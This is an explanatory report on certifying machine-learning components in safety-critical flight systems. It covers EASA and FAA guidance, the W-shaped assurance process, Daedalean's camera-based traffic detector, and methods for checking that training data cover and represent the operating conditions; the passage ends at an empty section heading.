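# Data requirements and real-world testing for AI in safety-critical flight systems

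## Machine learning in flight computers: the background

In machine learning, engineers collect examples of a task instead of writing rules for it, and a training program adjusts a mathematical model until its answers fit those examples. Aircraft makers are turning to this method for tasks that nobody has managed to write down as rules, such as spotting another aircraft against cloud or hills in a camera image. The part of a flight system that learns its behaviour through training is called the learned component. Before an aircraft can rely on this component, the makers must convince an aviation authority that it is safe enough for the job. Their main evidence is the data they used to train and check the model, and tests of the finished equipment on the ground and in the air. How much of each they need depends first on what happens when the component makes a mistake.

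### Flight computers and the price of failure

An aircraft's electronic systems are called avionics. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) lists communication, navigation, flight control, monitoring and displays as examples. Many avionics are embedded real-time systems, which are computers built into a machine and required to give each answer before a fixed deadline. A correct answer that comes late is still a fault, because the aircraft has moved by then.

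In the strict sense, a function is "safety-critical" if its failure when the aircraft needs it would be catastrophic. This definition appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on large aeroplanes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Engineers also use the term more loosely for anything whose failure could injure someone. The guidance grades failures by their effects and gives each grade a probability that the designer should not exceed. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, assigns each grade a design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous the development must be.

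| Category of failure | Effect | Usual upper limit, per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few people other than the crew seriously or fatally hurt | 10^-7 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; much more work for the crew; possible injuries | 10^-5 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | 10^-3 (no calculation needed) | D |
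| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

The figure of 10^-9, one in a billion, goes back to the Concorde supersonic airliner. British regulators wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic system failures to stay below 10^-7 per flight hour. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed it had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10^-7 equally among them, which gave each a limit of 10^-9. The FAA treats this number as a convention, and it has worked in service. Meeting it does not replace engineering judgement or excuse a design in which a single broken part could bring the aircraft down.

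Such figures suit parts that wear out, such as sensors, whose failure rates engineers can estimate from service records. A mistake in a requirement or a line of code is present from the start and has an effect whenever a particular input triggers it. Engineers used to find such mistakes by testing systems exhaustively, and they still can for simple systems. For complex systems, the FAA notes, either nobody can list all the possible states or there would be too many tests to run. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a planned and documented process for preventing mistakes and catching those that still occur, with more rigour where the consequences are worse.

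### How engineers assure written software

DO-178C puts this into practice for software. It sets 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. Developers write high-level software requirements based on what the system must do, then derive low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. They document the links between every step, so an inspector can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves and any requirement to its code and tests.

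Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. This measure is called structural coverage, and it has several grades. For example, a line of code might sound an alert if an intruder is close and the aircraft is above 300 feet. Statement coverage requires a test that runs the line. Decision coverage requires one test in which the alert sounds and one in which it does not. The strictest grade, modified condition/decision coverage, applies at level A and requires showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. In this example, that takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

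If no test reaches a piece of code, either a requirement or a test is missing, or the program contains something nobody asked for. Certification has to deal with both possibilities. *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues) describes the aim of certification as showing that the software performs its intended function correctly and completely, and that it contains no harmful unintended function.

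### Training, inference and generalization

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The network's behaviour depends on its weights. To set them, engineers show the network examples with known answers, such as images in which someone has drawn a box around every aircraft. A formula called the loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. The training program works out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce that error, changes the weights slightly, and goes through the examples again, often many times.

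Engineers divide their examples into separate sets before training begins. They use the training data to fit the model's weights. They keep the validation data out of fitting and use them to compare versions of the model and to detect overfitting, where a model memorises its examples and does badly on anything else. They use the test data to measure the performance of the final version. The test data lose their value if engineers keep reusing them, because choosing a model by its test score begins to fit the model to the test data. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, warn that trying several models on the test data needs careful control.

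Inference means running a trained network on a new input. In the flight systems that authorities are now considering, engineers freeze the weights before the aircraft takes off, so the network does not learn in service. Its usefulness therefore depends on generalization, the ability to give good answers on inputs that were not among its training examples. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. It does not measure performance on data from other sources, so a small gap on new photographs from one summer over Switzerland is little evidence of how the model will perform in winter over the sea.

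### Where DO-178C stops working

Machine learning makes it hard to write complete requirements for a flight system. A team can specify that the system must detect an aircraft of a given size at a given distance, but it cannot write the steps for deciding which pixels make up an aircraft. If it could, it would not need a neural network. The network learns from examples instead, so the data "(invisibly) contains the requirements", as Schweiger and colleagues put it when summarising an earlier report. Some of those requirements may be unintended. Cima and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises helicopters by a brand logo. No engineer would have specified this, but a network could learn it if most of the helicopters in the training images carry the logo.

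Traceability is also a problem. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, argue that mapping particular weights to particular functions is practically impossible. Loading the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C allows for other software, does not help. The standard would then require the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which for a large network is the same problem.

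Full structural coverage is hard to reach in hand-written software and is meaningful when reached, but a neural network can reach it with very few tests. The code of a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, with hardly any branches, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one random input covered 100 percent of it. Researchers have tried counting neurons instead of lines of code. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons of a network. In its own trial on LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, two inputs activated every neuron, yet faulty behaviour in unusual cases still turned up afterwards. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single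 test case can reach full coverage.

Dmitriev and colleagues propose training the network before the software process begins and treating the finished network as a set of low-level requirements. The existing standard has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so they conclude that a network whose failure would be minor can meet it. Collins Aerospace has since agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance for a level D network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The argument does not extend to levels A to C, where the standard does have objectives for low-level requirements.

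The other way is to check the network's output for every valid input, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes. This gives coverage that no sample of tests can match, but it needs a small input space. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image, for example, consists of 786,432 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits.

Standards bodies reached a similar conclusion early on. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compared existing standards for software, hardware and systems with common machine learning practice. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance is not enough on its own. Regulators have responded with a W-shaped process that adds checks on the data and the training to the usual assurance sequence.

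### A camera that looks for other aircraft

Daedalean's traffic detector is the worked example of such a component in Cima and colleagues. Many aircraft already carry a collision avoidance system that depends on equipment in the other aircraft, so it misses gliders and drones without that equipment. The detector supplements this system and needs no equipment in the other aircraft.

It has four parts:

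- A **camera** on the nose takes 12-megapixel colour images at a fixed rate.
- **Pre-processing**, in conventional software, masks out any part of the aircraft itself, adjusts the image to a standard brightness and contrast, and cuts it into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A full frame needs at least 54 of them.
- The **neural network** takes each tile and returns boxes around whatever it classes as an airborne object, with a category such as aeroplane, helicopter or drone and a confidence between 0 and 1.
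- The **tracker**, again conventional software, joins boxes from successive frames into tracks. About once a second it reports each object's position, size and time to collision.

The network has no memory of earlier frames, and the tracker makes up for some of its mistakes. A first detection opens only a tentative track, which the tracker does not report until further detections confirm it, so a single false box need not cause an alert. If the network then misses the object in a few frames, the tracker can extend the track along its expected path instead of losing the intruder. The designers deliberately kept learning out of the other parts because they wanted the part that is hardest to guarantee to be as small as possible. They could instead have trained one network to move the aircraft's control surfaces directly from camera images.

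The study considers two uses of the detector, each in daytime and in weather good enough to fly by sight. In one, it advises a pilot through a cockpit display, and in the other, it sends its output to a fully autonomous flight control system. The two uses share the same equipment but differ in how serious a failure would be.

| What goes wrong | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous flight |
|---|---|---|
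| The detector stops and reports it | Minor | Minor; hazardous if another aircraft is a threat |
| It stops without warning, no threat present | Major | Hazardous |
| It stops without warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| It gives misleading output without warning | Major; hazardous if a threat is present | Catastrophic |

Under the direct correspondence between categories and levels, the worst case calls for level B with a pilot and level A without one. Daedalean intends the detector for light aircraft, helicopters and electric vertical take-off aircraft, whose rules use the same categories but can attach different numbers to them. Having a pilot lowers the severity by one category, but Cima and colleagues state that this assumes the crew keep looking out as carefully as they did before they had the device. That is a lot to expect of a crew when the device does the looking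 for them. If they become less careful, the middle column is too lenient.

### Why data and flight tests need each other

Suppose a network finds 99 of every 100 helicopters in its test data. That rate applies in flight only if the camera encounters the same conditions in the same proportions. Cima and colleagues say that any guarantee requires the development data and the images in operation to be fair samples of the same range of situations. If the test data contain no images with a low sun, testing will not reveal that a network fails in low sun, even with another million images of the same kind. A team can list the conditions it thinks important and check that the data include them, but the people who write the list usually also planned the data, so they may have missed the same conditions in both.

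Simulators have the same limit, since they reproduce only the effects their makers thought to include. Tests on a desktop computer also miss some effects. Engineers train a network on powerful machines and then convert it for a small onboard processor, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the differences between the two can subtly change its behaviour. In flight, the real lens, light, vibration and processor all affect the component together while it works to a deadline, so flight tests can reveal effects that nobody anticipated.

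Flight tests cannot replace the data, however. A failure rate of 10^-9 per hour means one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying, on average, so no test programme can establish such a rate by counting failures. A few hundred hours of flight also include few close encounters with other aircraft, in few kinds of weather. If the detector misses a helicopter against a low sun on one of those flights, the engineers learn that their data had a gap. To find out how often the network would make that mistake, and whether retraining has fixed it, they have to collect images of similar encounters.

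## The rules and standards a project must meet

As of December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has a binding rule written for learned components. The general rules for aircraft systems still apply, so a company seeking approval must show that its equipment performs its intended function and that its failures carry an acceptable risk. For a trained network, the company and the authority must agree for each project on what evidence will show this. EASA records such agreements in Certification Review Items, and it can add a special condition, an extra requirement for a design that the existing rules were not written for. The FAA uses issue papers in much the same way. The other texts a developer will meet are guidance, proposals or drafts, which show what the authorities are likely to ask for.

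### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The guidance in use is EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024. It sets objectives for managing data, training and checking a model, explaining its output and designing for the people who use it. EASA describes these as a first usable set, not definitive guidance, and following them does not guarantee approval. They gain regulatory force when EASA applies them to a project through a Certification Review Item or special condition. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already done this for several manufacturers and suppliers.

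EASA plans to turn this guidance into rules in two stages. It published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The NPA contains general specifications for assurance, human factors and ethics. It responds to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI that EASA is to carry into aviation rules. Public comments closed in March 2026. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. The proposal has no legal force until EASA adopts it.

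The second proposal is due to adapt the general specifications to each area of aviation, such as aircraft design, crew licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but in September Ryan still described it as forthcoming. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the phase of EASA's programme that includes this rulemaking runs until 2027. The rules could therefore change before a project that starts now is finished.

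EASA released a concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic. It also extends the guidance to aircraft and other systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap. In early December 2026 EASA's website still listed it as a proposal, so Issue 02 remains the guidance to work from.

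### Automation levels and the limits on criticality

EASA classifies AI applications by how they divide work between the system and its user. The table gives examples of how EASA's definitions apply to a traffic detector like Daedalean's.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Counts aircraft in recorded video for later statistics |
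| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Shows nearby traffic to the pilot |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Starts an avoiding turn while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention at the time | Steers an aircraft with no pilot away from traffic |

Issue 02 and NPA 2025-07 cover AI Levels 1 and 2, and Proposed Issue 03 adds Level 3. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels A to E, and even a Level 1 display can be dangerous if the crew rely on it. A developer therefore needs to establish both the AI level and the design assurance level at the start.

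The assurance level is the stricter limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only learned components that contain no item at level A or B. A company cannot lower the level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. The draft joint standard for machine learning sets the same limit, and the FAA encourages companies to start with low-criticality projects.

Judged by severity alone, the traffic detector would need level B with a pilot and level A without one, so both versions would be out of reach. Daedalean is nevertheless seeking approval at level C for a version that advises pilots, probably because it is meant for light aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes a "safety continuum" in which society expects the highest level of safety from scheduled passenger flights and accepts more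 risk elsewhere. It suggests that level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control. An approval for light aircraft would therefore not show that the same detector was acceptable on an airliner.

Both authorities are also starting with models that do not change in flight. EASA's current guidance focuses on offline supervised learning, in which engineers train the model on labelled examples before it enters service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. A company can train an update on data recorded from aircraft in service, but it must assure each new version before installing it. If a system adapts in flight, nobody can check each version in advance, so the company would have to assure the learning process itself. In 2024 the FAA expected this to remain a research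 topic for more than three years.

Adding reinforcement learning to Proposed Issue 03 does not by itself remove this limit, because engineers can train a model that way on the ground and then freeze it. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, which makes tests repeatable.

### The W-shaped process, step by step

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left side goes down from the requirements for the aircraft to those for each system, and then to the software and hardware. The right side goes back up through tests of the parts, the systems and the aircraft, each against the requirements at the same level. Neural networks don't fit the left side, because their weights are set by training and nobody can derive them from the requirements above.

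The W-shaped process adds a second V for the data and the model. It is the framework for learning assurance, EASA's term for the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process. EASA's guidance and the draft joint standard both use the W-shaped process, though their diagrams differ slightly. The sequence below combines the steps and objectives that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe.

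1. The team writes the requirements for the learned component. They state its task, the measures of its performance and its operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which it must work. The system safety assessment supplies the assurance level. The team also produces an architecture that marks where the component begins and ends. In the traffic detector, the component would include the software that cuts images into tiles, because the draft standard counts the data processing that a model needs as part of the component.

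2. The team collects and prepares the data. It first writes requirements for their quality, such as how complete they must be and how accurate the labels must be. It then produces separate training, validation and test sets, with a record of where the data came from and how the team processed them. EASA's objectives require a check of the finished sets against the quality requirements.

3. The team designs the model, trains it and chooses between versions. This step produces a trained model and a record that links that exact version to its data, settings and training runs. If the company wants to use the reliability of its training software as part of the safety evidence, it must qualify that software, which means showing that the tool itself is dependable. EASA prefers companies to rely on checks of the finished model instead.

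4. The team verifies the trained model on independent test data that reflect operating conditions. It measures performance and calculates an upper limit on the generalization gap. It also adds noise, small changes and abnormal conditions to see whether the output stays acceptable. The results show whether the model meets the requirements from step 1.

5. The team converts the trained model into the inference model, the version that will run on the aircraft. It documents every change and shows that none of them degrades the model's behaviour. One way to do this is to run the same inputs through both versions and compare the outputs.

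6. The team builds the inference model into the flight computer. Here it follows DO-178C for the software and DO-254, the corresponding standard for airborne electronic hardware. It produces code, hardware and test results, as in any other avionics project. Tests of these separate parts cannot establish that the finished product still behaves like the trained model, so the team has to repeat that comparison once it has put the parts together.

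7. The team tests the complete system against its requirements, and then the aircraft with the system installed. Hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the real flight computer receives simulated or recorded sensor signals, belong here, as do the flight tests that support approval.

In the draft standard, "validation" means checking that the requirements and architecture are correct, complete and suitable. This differs from comparing models on validation data, so the term can cause confusion.

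The diagram also makes the work look more orderly than it is. A team building a camera system has to fly long before step 7, because it needs images for step 2. If the model fails in step 4, the cause may be a gap in the data or a requirement that nobody can meet, and the team has to go back to an earlier step. Changes after approval can reopen the process too. If the company replaces the processor, it must work out which objectives the change affects and meet those again.

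### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

A company can follow DO-178C to show that its conventional software is acceptable, because both the FAA and EASA recognise that standard. No equivalent exists yet for machine learning. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing one together, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, sets out the scope of the first issue of the standard. It covers equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and ground systems for air traffic management. It applies only to models that engineers train by supervised learning and then freeze, and only where the hazard assessment gives level C or lower. It excludes information security and human factors. A later issue will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

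The joint committee dates from 2019. SAE International's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, when the two bodies were aiming to publish in June 2026, but they missed that date. The EUROCAE working group's web page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked examples have a target of 30 June 2027, so even if the standard is published on time, its first users may have to interpret it without this material for six months.

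Once the standard is published, each authority must still decide whether to accept it as a way of complying with its rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the two sides have different reservations. In 2025, EASA was mainly worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its own rulemaking. It also wanted the standard to draw on a wide range of real projects and to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems.

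The FAA's objection goes deeper. It thinks the draft puts too much weight on how a company develops a model and too little on measurements of the model that ends up on the aircraft. It has proposed six properties for companies to turn into requirements and support with evidence:

- precision, or how closely the output matches the expected answers in the data;
- behaviour, both inside the ODD and outside it;
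- expected error when the model makes predictions in use;
- the statistical confidence in the calculated output;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- completeness of the data across the valid range of inputs.

The FAA has good reason for its position, since a team can document every step of its work and still train a poor model. But most of these measurements are only as good as the data behind them, and finding gaps in the data depends on the disciplined planning and checking in the draft standard. A company that wants approval from both authorities would be wise to prepare the process records and the measurements together.

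In this list, the FAA uses "unintended behaviour" to mean output for inputs outside the ODD. A network that recognises helicopters by a company logo can go wrong well inside the ODD, so under the FAA's definitions that fault would have to show up as an error in the measurements.

### What the FAA has issued since its 2024 roadmap

The FAA's roadmap creates no new requirements. In it, the FAA proposes to use existing aviation rules wherever they work and to learn from individual projects before writing general guidance. The FAA expected that authorities might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years (2027 to 2029). It also listed the documents it intended to produce in the meantime.

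| Planned document | Purpose | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Ask companies to disclose their use of AI and discuss approval early | Draft in late 2024 |
| Policy memo | List the points that the FAA and a company should consider in an issue paper | Draft in late 2024 |
| Certification position papers | Set out stable policy for particular uses, based on several projects | Early 2026 |
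| Advisory circulars | Give general guidance, harmonised with other authorities | None set |

None of these documents appears to have been published. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page, last updated on 28 September 2026, listed no drafts. The FAA may have working versions that it shares with applicants, but a developer cannot plan around a text that is not public. The agency has published research, including a 2026 report on runway alignment, but research reports do not specify what evidence the FAA will accept.

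The FAA's *Q4 2025 Small Airplane Issues List* (2025), dated 30 December 2025, states that any proposal to use AI software in a small aeroplane will require the agency's involvement. It refers companies to DO-178C and to the FAA circular that recognises it. Under a separate entry, companies must also consult the FAA about any autopilot that can adapt in operation, a subject on which the agency was still drafting policy. The list also covers processors with several active cores, which need an accepted method of compliance, so the choice of a flight computer for a neural network can raise a separate certification question.

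The clearest precedent is the issue paper that the FAA approved for Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude adviser. Collins began with a white paper describing the network and its ODD, the data and training procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The case was deliberately easy because the system was level D and a pilot made every decision. The network also replaced a slower conventional algorithm, which could presumably supply correct answers for training and testing. No such algorithm exists for detecting aircraft in camera images, so people have to determine what the images show.

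### PilotEye and Ailumina Vista

Daedalean's traffic detector is a harder test of the system. The company has been developing it into PilotEye for aeroplanes, with the American avionics maker Avidyne, and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate for PilotEye. Such a certificate approves a change to an existing aircraft design. Avidyne asked EASA to validate the approval at the same time, so that the two authorities could follow the work together.

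AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* reported in June 2025 that both products were intended to meet level C. Staff from the two authorities had made several week-long visits to Daedalean and completed two of the four audits. The third began that summer, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. In standard FAA practice, the four audits cover planning, development, verification and a final review, so the two still unfinished were the ones in which inspectors examine test results most closely.

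The expected date has moved repeatedly, and the latest estimate has also passed. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025, and AIN later gave the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* then reported that EASA's AI programme manager expected early 2026 for an unnamed traffic detector.

No record of a certificate for PilotEye or Ailumina Vista had been found as of December 2026. An unpublicized approval is possible but unlikely for a product whose maker expected it to be the first of its kind. The published accounts do not explain the delay. The evidence may have been harder to produce or judge than the company expected, and the company's priorities may have changed. Destinus (2026), a maker of uncrewed aircraft for civil and military customers, announced on 5 January that it had bought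 Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and said that the civil aviation work would continue.

Five years after Avidyne's application, a developer planning a camera-based system at level C therefore still has no known approval to copy. The sensible course is to propose an ODD and a data plan to the authority before collecting most of the data, because a disagreement about either could make much of that data useless.

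## Defining operating conditions and checking that the data cover them

An operational design domain (ODD) begins as a plain description of the aircraft's job. The team turns this description into measurable conditions, uses them to write data requirements, and checks the collected data against those requirements. EASA specifies what each step must achieve but does not prescribe most of the methods, so a company has to choose and defend its own.

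### From the intended operation to the ODD

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) proposes a sequence that follows EASA's objectives. The team first writes a concept of operations, which says who uses the system, what it replaces, and which tasks fall to the person and which to the system. It includes step-by-step scenarios, some of them set outside the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The team uses this document to define the operational domain, the range of conditions for the whole system. It then breaks the system down into functions, identifies the ones that the learned component performs, and derives an operational design domain (ODD) for that component. EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "ODD" only for the learned component, whereas in work on self-driving cars "ODD"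 refers to the whole vehicle.

The ODD needs more detail than the operational domain because it has to guide the choice of data. The left column below gives the limits that Cima and colleagues set for the traffic detector. The same limits apply to the version that advises a pilot and the autonomous version. The right column suggests what each limit means for the images that reach the network.

| Operating limit | Conditions to define for the images |
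|---|---|
| From 300 feet above the ground to at least 15,000 feet above the ground and 25,000 feet above sea level | Type of terrain, and how much of the image it fills |
| Pitch (nose up or down) up to 30 degrees; roll up to 60 degrees either way | Height and tilt of the horizon |
| Field of view 66 degrees high and 220 degrees wide | Position of the other aircraft in the view, including the edges |
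| From one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset | Height of the sun and its direction relative to the camera |
| −15 to +55 °C, or −20 to +70 °C for short periods | Sensor noise and focus |
| Other aircraft at least 10 metres away | Apparent size of the other aircraft |
| Daylight and weather good enough to fly by sight | Visibility, cloud and background |

This translation matters for the time limit because the sun's height at a given time after sunrise depends on latitude and season. One hour after sunrise, the sun is about 15 degrees above the horizon at the equator in March, but only about 4 degrees at 60 degrees north in midwinter. A flight in either case would respect the limit, but the second would have far more glare. If a team recorded only the time of day, its data would not show this difference.

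Distance needs the same treatment. The camera's images are 2,800 pixels high. If one ordinary lens covers the full 66 degrees, an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan is about 7 pixels wide at 3 kilometres and more than 2,100 at 10 metres. The network works on tiles of 512 pixels, so the ODD includes aircraft that take up a tiny part of one tile and aircraft that spread over several.

EASA asks the company to trace each ODD parameter back to the operational domain where possible. Some parameters, such as contrast or blur from vibration, have no counterpart there because they come from the sensor. The range of one parameter may also depend on another. The ODD can be narrower than the operational domain if the network performs poorly in part of it. The rest of the system must then handle the difference, for example by telling the pilot that the detector is unavailable. Occasionally the ODD is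 wider, because examples from just beyond a limit can improve the network's performance near it.

Some important conditions have no natural scale. A team can measure roll in degrees, but it has to describe backgrounds in words such as "forest" or "broken cloud". EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background, so it expects specialists in both the aircraft system and the learned component to review the parameters, their ranges and the links between them.

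### Writing requirements for the data

Four of EASA's objectives govern the checks on the data. They come at different points in the project.

| Objective | When it applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | Before collection | Write the quality requirements for all training, validation and test data |
| DM-07 | Throughout the work on data | Verify the data against those requirements |
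| DM-08 | At the end, once the inference model has passed its tests on the flight hardware | Confirm that the ODD was right and that the test data cover all of it |
| LM-16 | After the trained model's tests | Confirm that the tests were complete, including performance for all pairs of ODD parameters |

The requirements under DA-04 cover relevance to the task, origin, labelling, format, accuracy, resolution, protection against corruption, completeness, representativeness, and independence between the three data sets. They also cover timeliness, which is the confidence that the data will still apply when the product is in use. EASA expects stricter requirements at higher assurance levels, and at low criticality it may accept some overlap between the test data and the other sets.

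A useful data requirement is specific enough that a dataset could fail to meet it. "The data shall include low sun" is too vague, because one photograph would satisfy it. A better version specifies the sun's height above the horizon and its angle from the other aircraft in the image, the share of encounters that must meet both conditions, and how accurate the labels must be. It also gives a source for that share so that a reviewer can question it.

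The team must decide which sensor faults belong in the ODD. Slight blur and electronic noise are part of normal operation, so they belong in the ODD with a stated range, and the data must include them. A camera that keeps sending the same frame has failed, and another function has to detect this. The team still needs recordings of such faults, or realistic imitations, to test that function. EASA also lists a subtler problem, the bias that arises when the camera used in development differs from the one on the aircraft.

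Rare cases come in two main forms. In an edge case, one condition is near the end of its range, such as a 58-degree roll. In a corner case, several conditions are extreme at once, such as a steep roll towards a low sun in haze. Some corner cases are impossible, like a glider high above the horizon with a lake behind it, and EASA asks the company to define these so that nobody searches for them. EASA also warns about inliers, which are wrong values that look normal. For example, a height of 3,000 feet entered for a flight at 8,000 feet would pass a range check.

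The company also needs data from outside the ODD. EASA expects the learned component's requirements to include monitoring the ODD and detecting inputs outside it, and expects the company to test the model on such inputs. For the traffic detector, these might include images taken at dusk or from below 300 feet. The system can use the aircraft's height above the ground to suppress its output below 300 feet, but it has no equally simple measurement for haze.

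### Completeness and the problem of combinations

Completeness and representativeness are easy to confuse because both involve comparing data with an ODD. In slides on a research project, EASA (2024) calls a data set complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative if its distribution is similar to that of the real inputs. A collection with one image of every combination of conditions would be complete but unrepresentative, because rare combinations would appear as often as common ones. A hundred thousand images from ordinary summer flights might represent summer flying well and still contain no corner cases.

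One way to check completeness is to divide the range of each parameter into bins and count the examples in each combination of bins. EASA describes this method, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with each added parameter. Suppose the traffic detector's ODD has eight parameters: height, pitch, roll, height of the sun, direction of the sun, visibility, background, and apparent size of the other aircraft. With five bins each, there are 5^8 = 390,625 combinations, and most would still have no examples after years of flying.

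LM-16 sets a more achievable target, which is to cover every combination of bins for each pair of parameters. Eight parameters form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, which gives 28 × 25 = 700 in total. One image covers 28 combinations, one per pair, so a few dozen carefully chosen images could cover all 700.

Because pairwise coverage needs so few images, it can miss combinations of three conditions. Low sun, haze and a distant aircraft might each appear with each of the others without any image having all three, so a network that fails only when all three coincide could pass. The same eight parameters have 7,000 combinations of three values, and one image covers 56 of them. If a team covered every pair with 40 images, it would cover at most 2,240 of these combinations, less than a third.

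Pairwise coverage has two other limits. It depends on how the bins are defined. If "low sun" means anything below 20 degrees, images at 18 degrees alone can fill the bin and leave the worst glare untested. Also, one image per pair is almost no evidence of how often the network fails under those conditions. LM-16 concerns performance evaluation, so each pair needs enough examples to give a meaningful error rate.

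A sensible plan therefore treats the 700 pairs as a minimum and adds the combinations of three or more that the specialists consider dangerous. Other coverage measures also have faults. One draws a boundary around all the samples and treats the space inside as covered. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that new samples inside the boundary then do not increase the measured coverage, and that the method scales poorly with the number of parameters.

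### Three measures of representativeness

To check representativeness, the team needs a target distribution, which is the share of the data that should fall in each bin. It then compares the observed shares with the target. EASA names the chi-squared test as one possible method for simple parameters such as altitude. For k bins it uses this formula:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n·pᵢ)² / (n·pᵢ)

Here n is the number of samples, pᵢ is the target share of bin i, and Oᵢ is the number of samples observed in it. The team compares the result with a limit that depends on the number of bins. The limit is usually set so that, if the data came from the target distribution, the result would exceed it only 5 percent of the time. A result above the limit therefore counts as evidence of a mismatch. The test needs an expected count of about five or more in every bin.

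The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the observed shares, Qᵢ, are from the target shares, Pᵢ:

D = Σ Pᵢ · log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The measure is zero when the two distributions match, and it is very sensitive to bins that should contain data but have little or none. An empty bin would make it infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give each empty bin a share of one in a million.

Cramér's V removes the number of samples from the chi-squared result:

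V = √(χ² / n)

Suppose the sun's height is divided into four bins, each with a target of 25 percent of the data, and the actual shares are 26, 25, 25 and 24 percent. Few engineers would worry about this difference. The chi-square limit for four bins is 7.8 at the 5 percent significance level.

| Number of samples | χ² | Verdict | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | Accept | 0.028 | 0.0004 |
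| 10,000 | 8 | Reject | 0.028 | 0.0004 |
| 1,970,000 | 1,576 | Reject | 0.028 | 0.0004 |

The shares are the same in every row, but χ² grows in proportion to the number of samples. Real data never match a target exactly, so with enough data the test will detect a difference, however small. A data team needs to know whether that difference is large enough to matter, and V and D measure its size.

### The DLR study of collision-avoidance data

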